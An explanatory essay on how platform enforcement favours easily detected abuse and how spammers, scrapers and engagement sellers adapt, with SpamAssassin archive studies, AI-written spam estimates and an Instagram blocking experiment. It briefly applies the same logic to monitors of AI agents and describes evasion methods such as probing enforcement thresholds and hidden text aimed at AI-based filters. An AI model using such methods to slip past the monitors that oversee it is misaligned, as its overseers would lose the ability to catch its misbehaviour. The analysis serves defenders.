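# Enforcement Against What Is Easiest to Detect, and How Adversaries Adapt

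## What happens when enforcement goes after what is easiest to detect

Detectability-driven enforcement means acting against misbehaviour in proportion to how easy it is to detect, not how much harm it does. Email providers, advertising networks and social media companies rarely choose this as a policy, but they end up with it because they handle far more material than their staff could read. They use programs to find likely abuse and act mostly on what the programs flag.

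People behind the abuse can adapt to enforcement. A spammer whose messages stop arriving can reword them, and a fraudster can take the same scheme to an advertising network with weaker checks. The number of enforcement actions may then stop being a reliable measure of how much abuse there is. The same problem arises with AI agents, which are AI models that carry out multi-step tasks using software tools. A monitor, a person or program that reviews an agent's actions for misbehaviour, will also find some kinds of misbehaviour more easily than others. But most evidence on how adversaries respond comes from older fields such as spam filtering and content moderation.

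### From a score to an action

A classifier is a program that scores how likely an item or account is to be abusive. Google's tutorial *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* uses the example of a spam filter that gives every email a score between 0 and 1. One email scores 0.99 and another 0.51. Somebody then has to choose a threshold, the score or activity level above which enforcement acts. A threshold of 0.5 sends both emails to the spam folder, while a threshold of 0.95 sends only the first.

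A higher threshold produces fewer false positives, which are legitimate items or accounts wrongly flagged as abusive, but it lets more real abuse through.

People who run filters usually worry more about false positives than about misses. Fawcett, in *“In vivo” spam filtering*, explains that a spam message that gets through is a slight irritation, while a filter that deletes a legitimate message may destroy something important without a trace. Suppose the filter's score is an accurate probability p that a message is spam, and a false positive does k times as much harm as a miss. Filtering the message then has an expected harm of (1 − p)k, and letting it through has an expected harm of p, so filtering is better only when p exceeds k/(k + 1). If a false positive is ten times as bad as a miss, the threshold should be about 0.91. One early filter that Fawcett describes used a threshold of 0.999,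 which amounts to treating the loss of one legitimate message as 999 times as bad as one spam message in the inbox.

Social networks face the same pressure at a larger scale. In *Predictive Response Optimization*, Meta engineers Wilson, Goh and colleagues (2025) note that even the best classifier makes thousands to millions of mistakes when a company runs it on every account. Companies usually respond by setting a "budget" for mistakes and catching as much abuse as they can within it. In *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*, Rosen (2021) defended a high threshold for automatically removing hate speech, arguing that a lower one would remove posts from people who were describing or condemning hate speech they had experienced.

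Enforcement drifts towards clear cases for a good reason, but a clear case is not necessarily a harmful one. A million copies of the same junk link are easy to recognise, while well-written messages from a scammer who patiently persuades one person to hand over their savings may look much like ordinary conversation.

Platforms can also act on less certain cases. According to Rosen, Facebook may show a doubtful post to fewer people or send it to a human reviewer. Wilson and colleagues argue that choosing among such responses matters more than making the yes-or-no decision more accurate, because a mild response, such as a puzzle or a forced login, burdens a legitimate user much less than a ban. This reduces the bias towards easy cases, but it does not help with abuse that scores so low that nobody looks at it.

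### What the published numbers count

A detector's recall is the share of all abuse that it catches, and its precision is the share of what it flags that is actually abuse. Only precision is easy to measure. According to Meta's *Precision*, the company has people relabel a sample of the content it has acted on and counts how much of it broke the rules. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) reports precision of around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026, so roughly one action in eleven or twelve was a mistake.

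A sample of removed posts can't be used to measure recall, the share of all abuse that a detector catches, because it contains none of the abuse that went undetected. A detector with 91% precision could therefore be catching nine tenths of the abuse or one tenth.

A common workaround is the seeded test, in which the operator runs known examples of abuse through a detector and measures the share it catches. That share reflects the detector's true recall only if the examples resemble the abuse people are producing now.

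The proactive rate, the share of removed content that the company found before any user reported it, can also mislead. Rosen reports that this rate rose from 23.6% to over 97% for hate speech. That is a real change in who finds the content, but the rate again covers only removed content, and Rosen concedes that it "doesn't tell us what we are missing".

Prevalence is the share of all items, accounts or views that is abusive, whether or not it is caught. Facebook (2019) compares measuring it to measuring the concentration of a pollutant in the air. The company samples what people viewed, has the sample labelled, and works out what share broke the rules. A post with a million views is a million times as likely to enter the sample as a post with one. A post that the company removes before anyone sees it therefore does not count, and one that it removes after a day counts for that day's views.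 Rosen, a Meta executive answering critical press coverage, gave the prevalence of hate speech in 2021 as about 0.05%, or 5 views in every 10,000. He had an interest in which metric he chose, but the method does have an advantage over counting removals, because the sample does not depend on what the detectors flagged.

Crime statistics have the same split. England and Wales have both police records and a household survey that asks people what crimes they have experienced. The Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR, 2024) judges that, for many types of crime, the police figures are a better indicator of police activity than of crime trends. A platform's removal count is equivalent to the police figures.

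### Adaptation, selection and displacement

Suppose that the abuse on a platform becomes harder to catch. That could happen in at least three ways.

Adaptation means that the same adversary changes its behaviour in response to enforcement. Wilson and colleagues describe a small case on Instagram, where automated accounts were scraping user data (copying it in bulk). In spring 2023 the company began showing suspected scrapers a warning that blocked all further requests until the account acknowledged it. About a month later, traffic from some of these accounts had begun resuming almost immediately after the warning appeared. The engineers concluded that some scrapers had learned to get past it.

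Selection produces a similar pattern without any learning. Enforcement removes the adversaries who are easy to catch, so those who remain are harder to catch even though none of them has changed. *Heterogeneity's Ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1985), a population statistics paper, is the classic treatment of this effect. It gives the example of released prisoners, whose rate of reoffending falls with time since release. The rate would fall even if no individual reformed, as long as one group had a high constant risk of reoffending and the other a low one. The high-risk group would return to prison sooner, so those still free would increasingly be low-risk.

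The numbers in their illustration can also be applied to abuse. Suppose 80% of spam accounts are crude, with a 6% chance of being banned each week, and 20% are careful, with a 1% chance. In the first week the platform bans about 5% of the accounts. By week 75 it bans only about 1.4% of those left. No account has changed its behavior, though anyone who watched the decline would suspect that the spammers had got better.

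Displacement means that abuse moves to another place, channel or tool where enforcement is weaker. European card payments may be an example. Since 2020, law in the European Economic Area has required strong customer authentication, an extra identity check, on many payments. The European Banking Authority (EBA, 2025), reporting jointly with the European Central Bank, found card fraud 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the area, where the law does not require the check. It also found that new kinds of fraud often target exempted payments. This fits displacement, but the comparison between regions alone cannot show that any fraudster moved, because fraud on payments leaving the area may already have been higher before the rule came in.

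Criminologists use "displacement" more broadly. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Defining Displacement* lists changes of time, place, target and type of offence, and "tactical" displacement, in which offenders change their methods. For online abuse, it is more useful to call a change of method "adaptation", because the platform still hosts that abuse and could in principle find it, whereas it cannot see abuse that has moved to another company.

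Research on offline crime gives good reason not to assume that abuse will move elsewhere when enforcement targets it. A 2008 review by Guerette and Bowers, summarised by the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, covered evaluations of projects that made particular crimes harder to commit. Researchers found displacement in 26% of the instances where they looked for it. In 27%, they found the opposite effect, with crime also falling in places or ways that the project had not targeted. Moving is probably easier for a spammer than for a burglar, so the rates online could be quite different.

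A platform may remove fewer items because adversaries have learned to evade detection, because the easiest targets are gone, or because the abuse has moved elsewhere. *Platform Adaptation Under Governance Interventions* (2026) uses the term "adjacent substitution" for cases where the targeted behaviour declines but a similar behaviour serves the same purpose, and argues that platforms often see only the decline.

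The number of removals also changes for reasons unrelated to any of the three. Meta's *Content actioned* gives the example of spammers who share 10 million posts with the same malicious link. When the company removes them all, its count rises sharply, mainly because the spammers used a crude method that month. The count may later fall sharply even if detection is improving.

Meta can also change the number of removals by adjusting its own systems. In early 2025 it raised the thresholds of its automated systems, having estimated that one or two in every ten of its removals might be mistakes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) records that removals then fell across a range of policy areas, while prevalence stayed about the same for most kinds of violation and rose slightly for bullying and violent content on Facebook. Someone with only the removal counts might have wrongly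 inferred that abuse had dropped sharply or that much more of it was evading detection.

### When it pays to switch

Whether an adversary adapts depends partly on whether adapting is worth the cost. Suppose that an abusive item is worth v to its maker if it goes undetected and nothing if the platform catches it. The maker can produce it in an easy form, which the platform detects with probability d_e and which costs c_e to make, or in a hard form, with detection rate d_h and cost c_h. The expected profits are:

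- easy form: (1 − d_e)v − c_e
- hard form: (1 − d_h)v − c_h

The hard form is the better choice when its profit is larger. Subtracting one line from the other gives the switching condition:

(d_e − d_h)v > c_h − c_e

The left side is what the adversary gains from the lower chance of detection, and the right side is the extra cost of the harder form. If the platform catches 95% of easy items and 20% of hard ones, the difference in detection rates is 0.75. An adversary whose undetected items are worth $1 each should switch whenever the hard form adds less than 75 cents to the cost of making an item.

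Improving detection of the easy form alone widens the gap between the two detection rates and strengthens the incentive to switch. If d_e rises from 0.80 to 0.95 while d_h stays at 0.20, the extra cost an adversary will accept to switch rises from 60% of the item's value to 75%. Improving detection of the hard form narrows the gap. The condition for switching doesn't include harm to victims, so the form adversaries switch to may be more or less harmful.

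The condition compares two forms of abuse, but an adversary can also stop. The hard form loses money if (1 − d_h)v is less than c_h. If the easy form loses money too, a rational adversary gives up. Strong detection of both forms can therefore deter abuse rather than change its form.

The idea goes back at least to *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004), which models spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary. The adversary looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that would bring a message below the threshold, and makes them only if they cost less than the gain from fooling the filter. A message either passes or fails, which corresponds to d_e = 1 and d_h = 0. The model also allows a penalty for detection. If the adversary suffers an extra loss f when caught, such as the loss of an established account, the left side of the condition becomes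 (d_e − d_h)(v + f). Harsher penalties make abuse less profitable overall, but they also increase the reward for evasion for anyone who continues.

In the model, the spammer also leaves some messages unchanged. If a message scores so far above the threshold that no changes worth making would bring it below, the spammer sends it as it is or not at all. We should therefore expect spammers to adapt only some of their messages, and the persistence of crude spam does not show that nobody is adapting.

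Dalvi and colleagues assume that both sides know all the costs and how the filter works, which they admit is unlikely in practice. A real adversary has to estimate d_e and d_h from feedback, meaning any sign that its action was detected. It learns much more from a blocked message, which is quick and clear feedback, than from a post that quietly loses its audience a week later. An adversary might meet the switching condition by a wide margin and still not switch, because it has not noticed that the platform is catching it.

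### A thousand abusive items

Suppose a platform has 1,000 abusive items a week, of which 800 are easy to detect and 200 are hard. At the detection rates above, it catches 95% of the easy items, or 760, and 20% of the hard ones, or 40. In total it removes 800 items and misses 200.

Now suppose the makers of 600 easy items switch to the hard form. The rest don't, perhaps because the hard form would take too much money or effort. The platform now catches 190 of the 200 easy items and 160 of the 800 hard ones, so it removes 350 items and misses 650.

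Removals have fallen by 56%, the residual has more than tripled, and true recall has dropped from 80% to 35%. But a seeded test that uses last month's examples in last month's proportions still gives a recall of 80%, because the detector is as good as before at catching those examples.

Selection and displacement can produce the same removal count. Suppose bans drive out the makers of 474 easy-to-detect items and nobody else changes anything. The platform again removes about 350 items, but this time it misses about 176. If those makers move their items to another platform instead, the first platform's figures are the same.

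| | Before | Adaptation | Selection | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy items on the platform | 800 | 200 | 326 | 326 |
| Hard items on the platform | 200 | 800 | 200 | 200 |
| Removed | 800 | 350 | 350 | 350 |
| Missed | 200 | 650 | 176 | 176 |
| True recall | 80% | 35% | about two thirds | about two thirds |
| Recall on old test examples | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Items moved to another platform | 0 | 0 | 0 | 474 |

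The two figures a platform readily has, the removal count and the old test, are the same across the last three columns. The residual distinguishes adaptation from selection and displacement, but telling those two apart requires looking at the other platform. The numbers are invented, and real cases will usually mix all three processes.

### What would show adaptation

A convincing case for adaptation starts with a change that follows enforcement, preferably in the feature that enforcement targets. Timing alone is weak evidence because abuse also changes for other reasons. In an archive of spam from 2002, Fawcett found that the word "christmas" surged late in the year, a seasonal change that filters did not cause, and that the vocabulary of the Nigerian money scam surged in week 18. Dalvi and colleagues formally distinguish ordinary drift in the data from change that is a function of the classifier.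 Outside events can also affect prevalence. The prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.15–0.16% in late 2025 to 0.20–0.21% in the second quarter of 2026, which Meta attributed to real-world events.

A comparison group solves much of this problem. If the platform enforces against some adversaries and leaves similar ones alone, or treats them differently, events such as Christmas affect both groups and only the enforcement differs. Random assignment is the best way to form the groups, and one experiment on Instagram used it to compare blocking with delayed removal. But a comparison group does not rule out selection, since a group's behavior may have changed only because enforcement removed its clumsiest members. Researchers also need to follow the same accounts or operators through the change, which can be difficult because a banned operator who returns with new accounts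 looks like a newcomer.

Platforms also need a way to measure abuse that does not depend on the detector they use for enforcement. Otherwise the data will miss the adversaries who adapted best. One option is to randomly sample what users viewed. Pinterest does this daily, according to *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026). It uses a model's risk scores to decide which items to sample more heavily, then corrects for this to keep the estimate unbiased. A person or model still has to label the sample, so this method will also miss abuse that fools the labeller.

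The Instagram scraping case meets these requirements unevenly. Wilson and colleagues first ran a randomised experiment with about 800,000 accounts in each group. Adding the warning cut scraping by 15% over two weeks, and the system chose the warning for 13% of its actions. A month later, after the experiment had been enlarged, that share had fallen to 4% because the warning had stopped working on some accounts. The randomised comparison therefore shows that the warning worked at first, but the evidence that scrapers adapted comes from a before-and-after change and the engineers' inspection of the traffic. That inspection is fairly persuasive, though new scrapers with better tools could have produced similar traffic.

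Total scraping still fell by 24% between early April and early May, which suggests that the adaptation did not cancel the benefit. But the company counted scraping with rules its analysts had written to recognise known attacks. A scraper that changed enough to escape those rules would have looked the same in the data as one that had stopped.

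## Email spam: one filter's releases against twelve years of messages

Researchers can track email spam over many years because some people collect it unfiltered. They set up spam traps, which are email addresses that nobody uses for real correspondence, so nearly everything that arrives is spam. Unlike the scraping counts on Instagram, these archives do not depend on what a detector caught.

In *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, Calais Guerra, Guedes and colleagues (2010) ran six releases of the spam filter SpamAssassin, dating from 2002 to 2009, on 2,223,353 spam-trap messages from 1998 to 2010. This let them see how well each release recognised spam from before and after its own time.

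### How SpamAssassin scores a message

SpamAssassin is a free, open-source spam filter. Its developers write rules, each describing one feature of a message, such as a misspelling of "Viagra" or a subject line in capital letters, and give each rule a score. The filter adds up the scores of the rules that a message matches:

total = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here wᵢ is the score of rule i, and xᵢ is 1 if the message matches that rule and 0 if it doesn't. If the total is above a threshold, usually 5.0, the filter treats the message as spam. For example, a message that matches rules with made-up scores of 2.1, 1.8 and 1.4 totals 5.3 and counts as spam. Without the third match, it would total 3.9 and get through.

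As in the model by Dalvi and colleagues, a spammer whose messages score far above the threshold gains nothing by dropping a single 2-point feature, so some techniques should persist even if spammers know the rules. SpamAssassin should otherwise be easy to adapt to, because its rules are public and spammers don't have to work out what it detects from blocked messages.

The developers change the rules often. Between the releases of October 2002 and July 2003, they removed 347 of the 655 rules and added 283 new ones.

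### What the six releases matched

Calais Guerra and colleagues first counted how many of each release's new rules the average message matched in each year. For five of the six releases, the number fell afterward. The exception was the 2009 release, which was less than a year old when the archive ended. Matches with the 2002 rules declined most slowly, but there was no earlier release to compare the rules with, so all 655 counted as new, however old they were.

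The researchers then checked which of the six complete rule sets had the most rules matching each message. Release 3.2.0, which they date to January 2007, was the best match for over 65% of the spam from 2006 but under 30% of the spam from 2007. Every release except the 2002 one did best on spam from the year before it came out.

Older kinds of spam did not disappear. In January and February 2010, the last two months in the archive, the newest release was the best match for 60% of messages, so an older one was better for about 40%. Calais Guerra and colleagues suggest that some spammers were still using old bulk-mail software or still believed in old methods. They conclude that a filter faces many adversaries at different stages rather than one opponent that evolves.

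Those two comparisons count matching rules, which isn't the same as catching spam. A third comparison applies the 5.0 threshold and sorts the messages into four groups by which releases would have flagged them. The table gives the share of each group that each release flagged. The last row weights the groups by size to give a rough estimate for the whole archive.

| Group | Share of archive | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 | 2005 | 2007 | 2009 |
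|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Classical" spam | 41% | 57% | 79% | 83% | 88% | 98% | 97% |
| Caught from 2007 on | 36% | 7% | 6% | 2% | 22% | 100% | 99% |
| Caught only in 2009 | 12% | 18% | 20% | 1% | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Hard for every release | 11% | 17% | 15% | 2% | 2% | 33% | 0% |
| All messages | 100% | 30% | 39% | 35% | 44% | 80% | 87% |

The second group is hard to reconcile with the idea that spammers react quickly. Release 3.2.0 flagged nearly all of it in 2007, but the group still made up almost half of all spam at the end of the archive, about three years later.

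The third group looks much more like adaptation. It was under 10% of spam every year until 2007, then began to grow, and release 3.2.0 flagged almost none of it. Spammers reworking their messages to pass that release would have produced this pattern, but so would a new kind of spam that appeared for unrelated reasons, because the developers could not have written rules for spam they hadn't seen.

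Most of the messages that were hard for every release of the filter to detect were sent before 2002. Calais Guerra and colleagues think an earlier filter had nearly eliminated this kind of spam and that the developers then stopped maintaining rules for it. It increased slightly in the last years of the archive, which is a reason to keep old rules. The researchers suggest running old and new filters together.

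### Extinction and co-existence

Pu and Webb (2006), in *Observed Trends in Spam Construction Techniques*, had earlier tracked how often spam matched each of 495 SpamAssassin tests. They classed 48% of the tests as cases of "extinction", in which the technique declined to zero or nearly zero during the study, and 13% as "co-existence", in which it kept a steady presence to the end. They classed the remaining 39% as "complex", which covers mixed or highly variable patterns.

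Irwin and Friedman (2008), in *Spam Construction Trends*, repeated Pu and Webb's analysis on 169,274 messages from 2003 to 2007 and classed 51% of the tests as extinct, 31% as co-existent and 18% as complex. Pu and Webb had not published their sorting method, so Irwin and Friedman devised their own. Their method also counts a test as extinct if hardly any messages ever matched it, so the 51% overstates how many techniques spammers took up and then abandoned.

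HTML obfuscation is the standard example of extinction. It uses a message's formatting code to break up words, so that the text looks ordinary to a reader but a simple filter doesn't recognize it. The technique spread in 2003 and slowly declined from the end of that year. Pu and Webb attributed the decline to filters. Calais Guerra and colleagues found that SpamAssassin's rules against the technique first appeared in release 3.0.0, in 2004, and took this as support for that explanation.

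I̶n̶ fact the dates fit badly, because the decline began before the release.

In *The Life of a SpamAssassin Rule* (2005), Justin Mason, a SpamAssassin developer, dates release 3.0.0 to mid-September 2004. That is three months later than the date Calais Guerra and colleagues give, which widens the gap. Other filters may still have caused the decline. Fawcett described filters that already stripped out bogus formatting code and counted it as a sign of spam. If so, the decline is weak evidence of how spammers respond to a SpamAssassin release.

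Illegal characters in subject lines, by contrast, became more common after SpamAssassin introduced a rule against them in 2003. They appeared in about 1% of spam before the rule and, after a brief dip, in about 5%. They declined only after 2008. Nobody has a firm explanation. Careless software for languages with other alphabets can also produce such characters, so part of the growth may have come from more spam in those languages rather than from a deliberate technique.

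Calais Guerra and colleagues probably used a different archive from Pu and Webb, though they believed it was the same one. They cite the Guenter archive, whereas Irwin and Friedman name Pu and Webb's source as the SpamArchive project, which Fawcett lists separately. This makes the two patterns more credible, since they appear in two collections.

Among the techniques that declined most steeply were malformed message identifiers, which fell from 23% of spam to 1%, and subject lines in capitals, which fell from 13% to 1%. Both are trivial to change. Five of the ten surviving techniques that Calais Guerra and colleagues list concern how the sending computer identifies itself, and one of these rose from 2% to 9%. By then, much spam came from networks of hijacked computers, and changing how those connect is presumably harder than rewording a subject line. This pattern is what the switching condition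 predicts, although the researchers did not measure how hard any of the changes would have been.

### How fast spam changes

Terry Sullivan, who worked with a volunteer group studying spam, thought the speed of change was exaggerated. In *Update from the Analysis & Characterization Group* (2003), he reported on about 2,500 spam messages spanning two and a half years and concluded that spam changes "but *very* slowly", with occasional bursts. The messages all came from one man, Juntunen, who writes (2004) that he had kept all his spam since late 2000 and had run some 12,000 messages through SpamAssassin for Sullivan to analyse.

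Sullivan used principal component analysis, which condenses many measurements into a few composite ones while keeping as much of the variation as possible. According to Calais Guerra and colleagues, two composites kept 86% of the information in the rule matches. One, with 70%, was stable over time, and the other, with 16%, changed. All the measurements came from one fixed set of rules, so any new spamming technique that no rule described would not have shown up as change.

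Larger samples from the same period suggest faster change. Notes on the Apache wiki from a 2004 conference describe a Microsoft study of mail that Hotmail users had classified by hand. The average spam message used 1.33 evasion techniques in 2003 and 1.73 in 2004, and one technique, adding links to legitimate sites, rose from 0% to 10% of spam. However, slides by Graham-Cumming covering the months up to April 2004 report that 80% of spam used tricks but that spam without them was increasing. Both could be true if some spammers were using more techniques while others stopped using any.

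In *Methods for Analyzing the Evolution of Email Spam*, Nachenahalli Bhuthegowda (2018) tested the question with classifiers each trained on a single year of spam from the Guenter archive. The classifier trained on spam from 2000 quickly lost accuracy on later years, but those trained on 2005, 2010 and 2015 stayed accurate across most of the period from 2000 to 2016. This seems to favour Sullivan, but the legitimate mail in every test came from the energy company Enron in about 2000 and 2001, so a classifier could do well by recognising Enron's mail. Names such as "dave" and "daren" were among the strongest signs of a legitimate message.

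### Did the filter cause the decline?

It is beyond reasonable doubt that spammers adapted to filters to some extent. Fawcett writes that early spam had predictable subject lines such as "MAKE MONEY FAST!", and that once filters scanned for such words, spammers began breaking them up with stray punctuation. This makes a message harder to read, and it is difficult to see why anyone would do it except to get past a filter. It remains uncertain how much of the decline after each SpamAssassin release was a response to that release.

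Much of the decline in matches after a rule's release could have happened anyway. Developers write rules for techniques that are common at the time, and Calais Guerra and colleagues found that new rules mostly targeted kinds of spam that had reached at least 10% of the total. A technique might rise and fall in popularity regardless of filters, with a share of 2%, 8%, 14%, 8% and 2% in five successive years. If the developers notice it in the third year, when it first exceeds 10%, and release a rule at the start of the fourth, matches will fall from 14% to 8% to 2% even though no spammer has reacted to the rule.

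Calais Guerra and colleagues interpret the peak in the year before each release as a sign that spammers adapt as soon as a release appears. This simpler explanation also predicts the peak.

Another problem with the sharp fall for release 3.2.0, from over 65% to under 30%, is that it measures whether 3.2.0 was the best of the six releases. One of the others was the 2009 release, whose developers had already seen the spam of 2007. A message that matched eight rules in the 2009 release and seven in 3.2.0 would count against 3.2.0, even if both flagged it easily.

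The study also does not measure delivered mail. The researchers switched off the checks against lists of known spam sources because they could not recover the old lists, and most people's mail passed through other filters as well. We cannot determine from these results SpamAssassin's recall in real use, or whether spammers who changed technique got more messages through.

They also did not follow individual spammers, so selection could explain some of the extinctions, since a technique disappears if the people who used it go out of business. Fawcett notes that one wave of the Nigerian money scam declined quickly after police arrested those responsible, and enforcement against spammers' payment processing could have a similar effect without any change in filtering.

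Mason offers a sharper test, though of only one rule. The rule looked for a particular format in the markers that separate the parts of a message, and matched about 17% of the project's spam collection and no legitimate mail. It entered the public code in May 2004 and reached ordinary users with release 3.0.0 that September. Matches should have started to drop in May if spammers were reading the code, or in September if they were reacting to the filter in use.

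Matches held steady over the summer and then declined very slowly. In May 2005 the rule was still catching a good portion of spam. Mason suspected that many spammers used pirated software they couldn't update, and that SpamAssassin was a minor target compared with AOL's filters, which protected far more potential victims. He chose the rule to show that a successful one can last, so it is not a typical case, but it shows that a public rule with no false positives in the collection could work for months without much response from spammers.

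On balance, the SpamAssassin record supports the view that a mixed population of spammers adapted slowly and partially, but not the stronger claim that each release made them abandon what it detected.

### Spam written by AI

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have since made it very easy to reword a message. *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (Hao, Tran and colleagues, 2025) estimates that by April 2025 AI wrote 51% of spam and 14% of the emails used in business email compromise, a fraud in which a targeted email asks someone, often a senior employee, to transfer money. The study used mail from February 2022 to April 2025 supplied by the email security company Barracuda, some of whose researchers were on the team.

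Nobody can know for certain whether a person or an AI wrote a given email. To check its detectors, Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) therefore assumes that people wrote practically all the mail sent before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. If a detector labels an email from before then as AI-written, that counts as a false positive.

The false positive rate is what makes an estimate possible. If a detector labels a share f of recent mail as AI-written, and has a false positive rate a and a recall r, the true share is:

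s = (f − a) / (r − a)

Since r is at most 1, the true share is at least (f − a)/(1 − a). For example, if a hypothetical detector labels 40% of recent mail as AI-written and has a 4% false positive rate, the true share is at least 37.5%. This assumes that human-written spam triggers the detector as rarely in 2025 as it did in 2022, which might not be true if people's writing has changed.

A bigger limitation for this report is that the sample consists of mail Barracuda had already detected as malicious or unsolicited, so the 51% is a share of caught spam. Suppose that people and AI each write half of all spam, and that a filter catches 90% of the human half and 60% of the AI half. AI would then account for only 40% of the caught spam. If AI-written spam were easier to catch, its share of caught spam would overstate its share of all spam.

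The study therefore cannot show whether AI helps spam get past filters. Hao and colleagues found that AI-written emails were more formal than human-written ones and had fewer grammatical errors, but were no more urgent in tone. Some of the AI-written emails were reworded versions of the same message, which Barracuda likens to the A/B testing marketers use to compare adverts. Spammers may well be testing which version gets past filters or attracts more clicks, but the emails alone don't show that anybody compared the results.

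Hao's descriptions of why attackers use AI differ in emphasis. In Wang (2025), *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds*, he says they mainly use it to improve the quality of their emails, not to change their strategies. In TechRepublic's *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam*, he says they mainly use it "to evade spam filters" and to reduce errors. The measurements are evidence of better writing and more variants, and evasion is a plausible inference from them.

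Hoxhunt's more recent *Phishing Trends Report* uses the opposite sample, phishing emails that got past filters and that users then reported. Phishing emails try to trick people into giving up passwords or money. AI-generated emails made up 1% to 4% of the reported emails for most of 2025, then 56% in December and 40% in January 2026.

A few large campaigns could account for such a large jump in one month. Hoxhunt also identified AI differently from Hao and colleagues. According to SC Media's *AI phishing, malicious SVGs continues after surge over holidays*, the signs included descriptive comments in an email's code, which would not appear in a message whose sender used AI only for the wording. The low figures for most of 2025 therefore neither contradict Hao and colleagues nor show that filters were especially good at stopping AI-written mail. Estimates from the security industry vary widely.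 ITPro's *'AI-generated phishing became the baseline' for hackers last year* cites a figure of 83% for phishing.

Hoxhunt's emails got past filters, which we can't establish for the emails in Barracuda's sample. But we don't know how many AI-written emails the filters stopped, so we can't tell whether AI improved the emails' chances of getting through. *'Cloudy with a Chance of Skynet' Defines 2025 Email Security* (Sivesind, 2026) quotes Hoxhunt's technology chief as saying that AI was making traditional phishing more convincing and harder to detect, but was not yet creating completely new attacks.

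Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters* (2026) provides clearer evidence of intent to evade. It reports over a million phishing emails since April 2026 that used hidden text, an old technique that now also targets AI-based filters. Barracuda detected all of these emails, so the count does not show how often the technique works.

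## Instagram engagement services: blocking compared with delayed removal

*Following Their Footsteps* (DeKoven, Pottinger and colleagues, 2018) reports a controlled experiment on Instagram against businesses that sold likes and followers. Instagram blocked the actions of some customers' accounts, undid those of others a day later, and left a control group alone. The spam archives have no such comparison group, so nobody can say how spam would have changed without SpamAssassin. Two of the five researchers worked at Facebook, Instagram's parent company (now Meta), so the team had access to data and controls that outsiders don't have.

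### Why sellers moved to real accounts

The simplest way to sell followers is to create fake accounts and have them follow whoever pays. DeKoven and colleagues write that platforms can easily detect this. Customers could also lose the followers they had bought. When Instagram purged fake accounts in 2014, Justin Bieber's follower count dropped by 3.5 million, according to Fortune (2017).

The five services in the study used their customers' own accounts. Customers handed over their Instagram passwords, and the service logged in and acted for them, imitating the traffic of Instagram's phone app. Three services, Instalex, Instazood and Boostgram, relied on reciprocity. They made the customer's account follow strangers or like their photos, hoping that some would do the same in return. Hublaagram and Followersgratis ran collusion networks, in which customers' accounts liked and followed one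 another.

Instagram could identify these accounts but did not want to ban them, because their owners also used them normally.

Enforcement appears to have pushed sellers from a method that is easy to detect to one that is hard to detect, but DeKoven and colleagues assert this shift without measuring it. The sellers of fake accounts may have changed their method, or they may have gone out of business and left the market to others.

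For *Paying for Likes?* (2014), De Cristofaro, Friedman and colleagues bought Facebook likes for pages they had set up as bait. Some sellers used disposable fake accounts, while others used real people or well-disguised accounts. About a month after the campaigns, Facebook had terminated only 74 of the accounts behind roughly 4,500 purchased likes, so even the disposable accounts were at little risk in the short term. One seller charged $70 for 1,000 "100% real likes" from around the world, and another advertised the same number for $20. If prices reflect costs, likes from real people or well-disguised accounts were much more expensive to produce. With so few terminations, some sellers had little reason to pay the extra cost.

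Instagram's systems already limited Followersgratis, which sent a lot of activity from a few internet addresses. DeKoven and colleagues therefore left it out of the experiment. The remaining services had survived earlier enforcement, so they were probably better than average at adapting.

### How the experiment worked

The researchers first opened more than 150 honeypot accounts, which exist only as bait, and signed them up with the services. Nobody used these accounts for anything else, so the researchers could attribute all activity on them to the services. Another 50 accounts that they did not sign up received no likes or follows.

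The researchers used the honeypots to learn what each service's activity looked like inside Instagram, then used this to find the other customers. Over 90 days in late 2017, Hublaagram had about a million customers and Boostgram had about 12,000. Instalex and Instazood, two franchises of one company that the researchers could not tell apart, together had about 122,000. The services earned an estimated total of about $1.4 million a month, nearly two thirds of which went to Hublaagram.

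Next, the researchers set activity thresholds. They did this separately for each autonomous system, a group of internet addresses under one operator, such as a hosting company. An account could make a certain number of likes or follows a day from that network, and Instagram acted only on the excess. (For Hublaagram, the researchers counted the actions an account received.)

On networks that ordinary users shared, the threshold was the 99th percentile of daily activity among accounts that did not use the services, so at most about 1% of ordinary accounts would exceed it on any day. Networks that carried only the services' traffic had no ordinary users to protect, so the researchers used the 25th percentile there. They fixed all the thresholds at the start of each trial so that the services could not shift them by changing their own activity.

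The researchers did not use these thresholds to recognise the services' customers, so a service that reduced its activity to stay below one remained visible in the data, unlike a scraper that escaped the analysts' rules in the later Instagram study.

For the main trial, the researchers divided Instagram accounts into ten equal bins by a fixed rule. This is as good as random assignment if the rule has nothing to do with how accounts behave. For six weeks, accounts in three of the bins received different treatment:

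- **Blocking:** likes and follows above the threshold failed immediately.
- **Delayed removal:** follows above the threshold succeeded, but Instagram removed them a day later.
- **Control:** Instagram took no action.

Instagram could not apply delayed removal to likes, so the experiment compares the two methods only for follows.

With only a tenth of accounts in each bin, the services might have overlooked the delayed removals. The researchers therefore ran a two-week trial on 90% of accounts, keeping the same control bin. Instagram used delayed removal in the first week and blocking in the second.

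### How the services reacted

All the services reacted immediately to blocked follows. Boostgram, the paper's main example, cut follows from blocked accounts to just below the threshold, then kept probing the threshold. The speed suggests that software made the adjustment, and the researchers found that publicly available code for one service checked for blocking.

This is much stronger evidence of adaptation than the spam archives provide. Selection cannot easily explain it, because the same services changed what they did with the blocked accounts and settled at a limit created by the enforcement.

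The adaptation was also partly a success for Instagram, because an account that stays below the 99th percentile follows no more people in a day than a very active ordinary user might.

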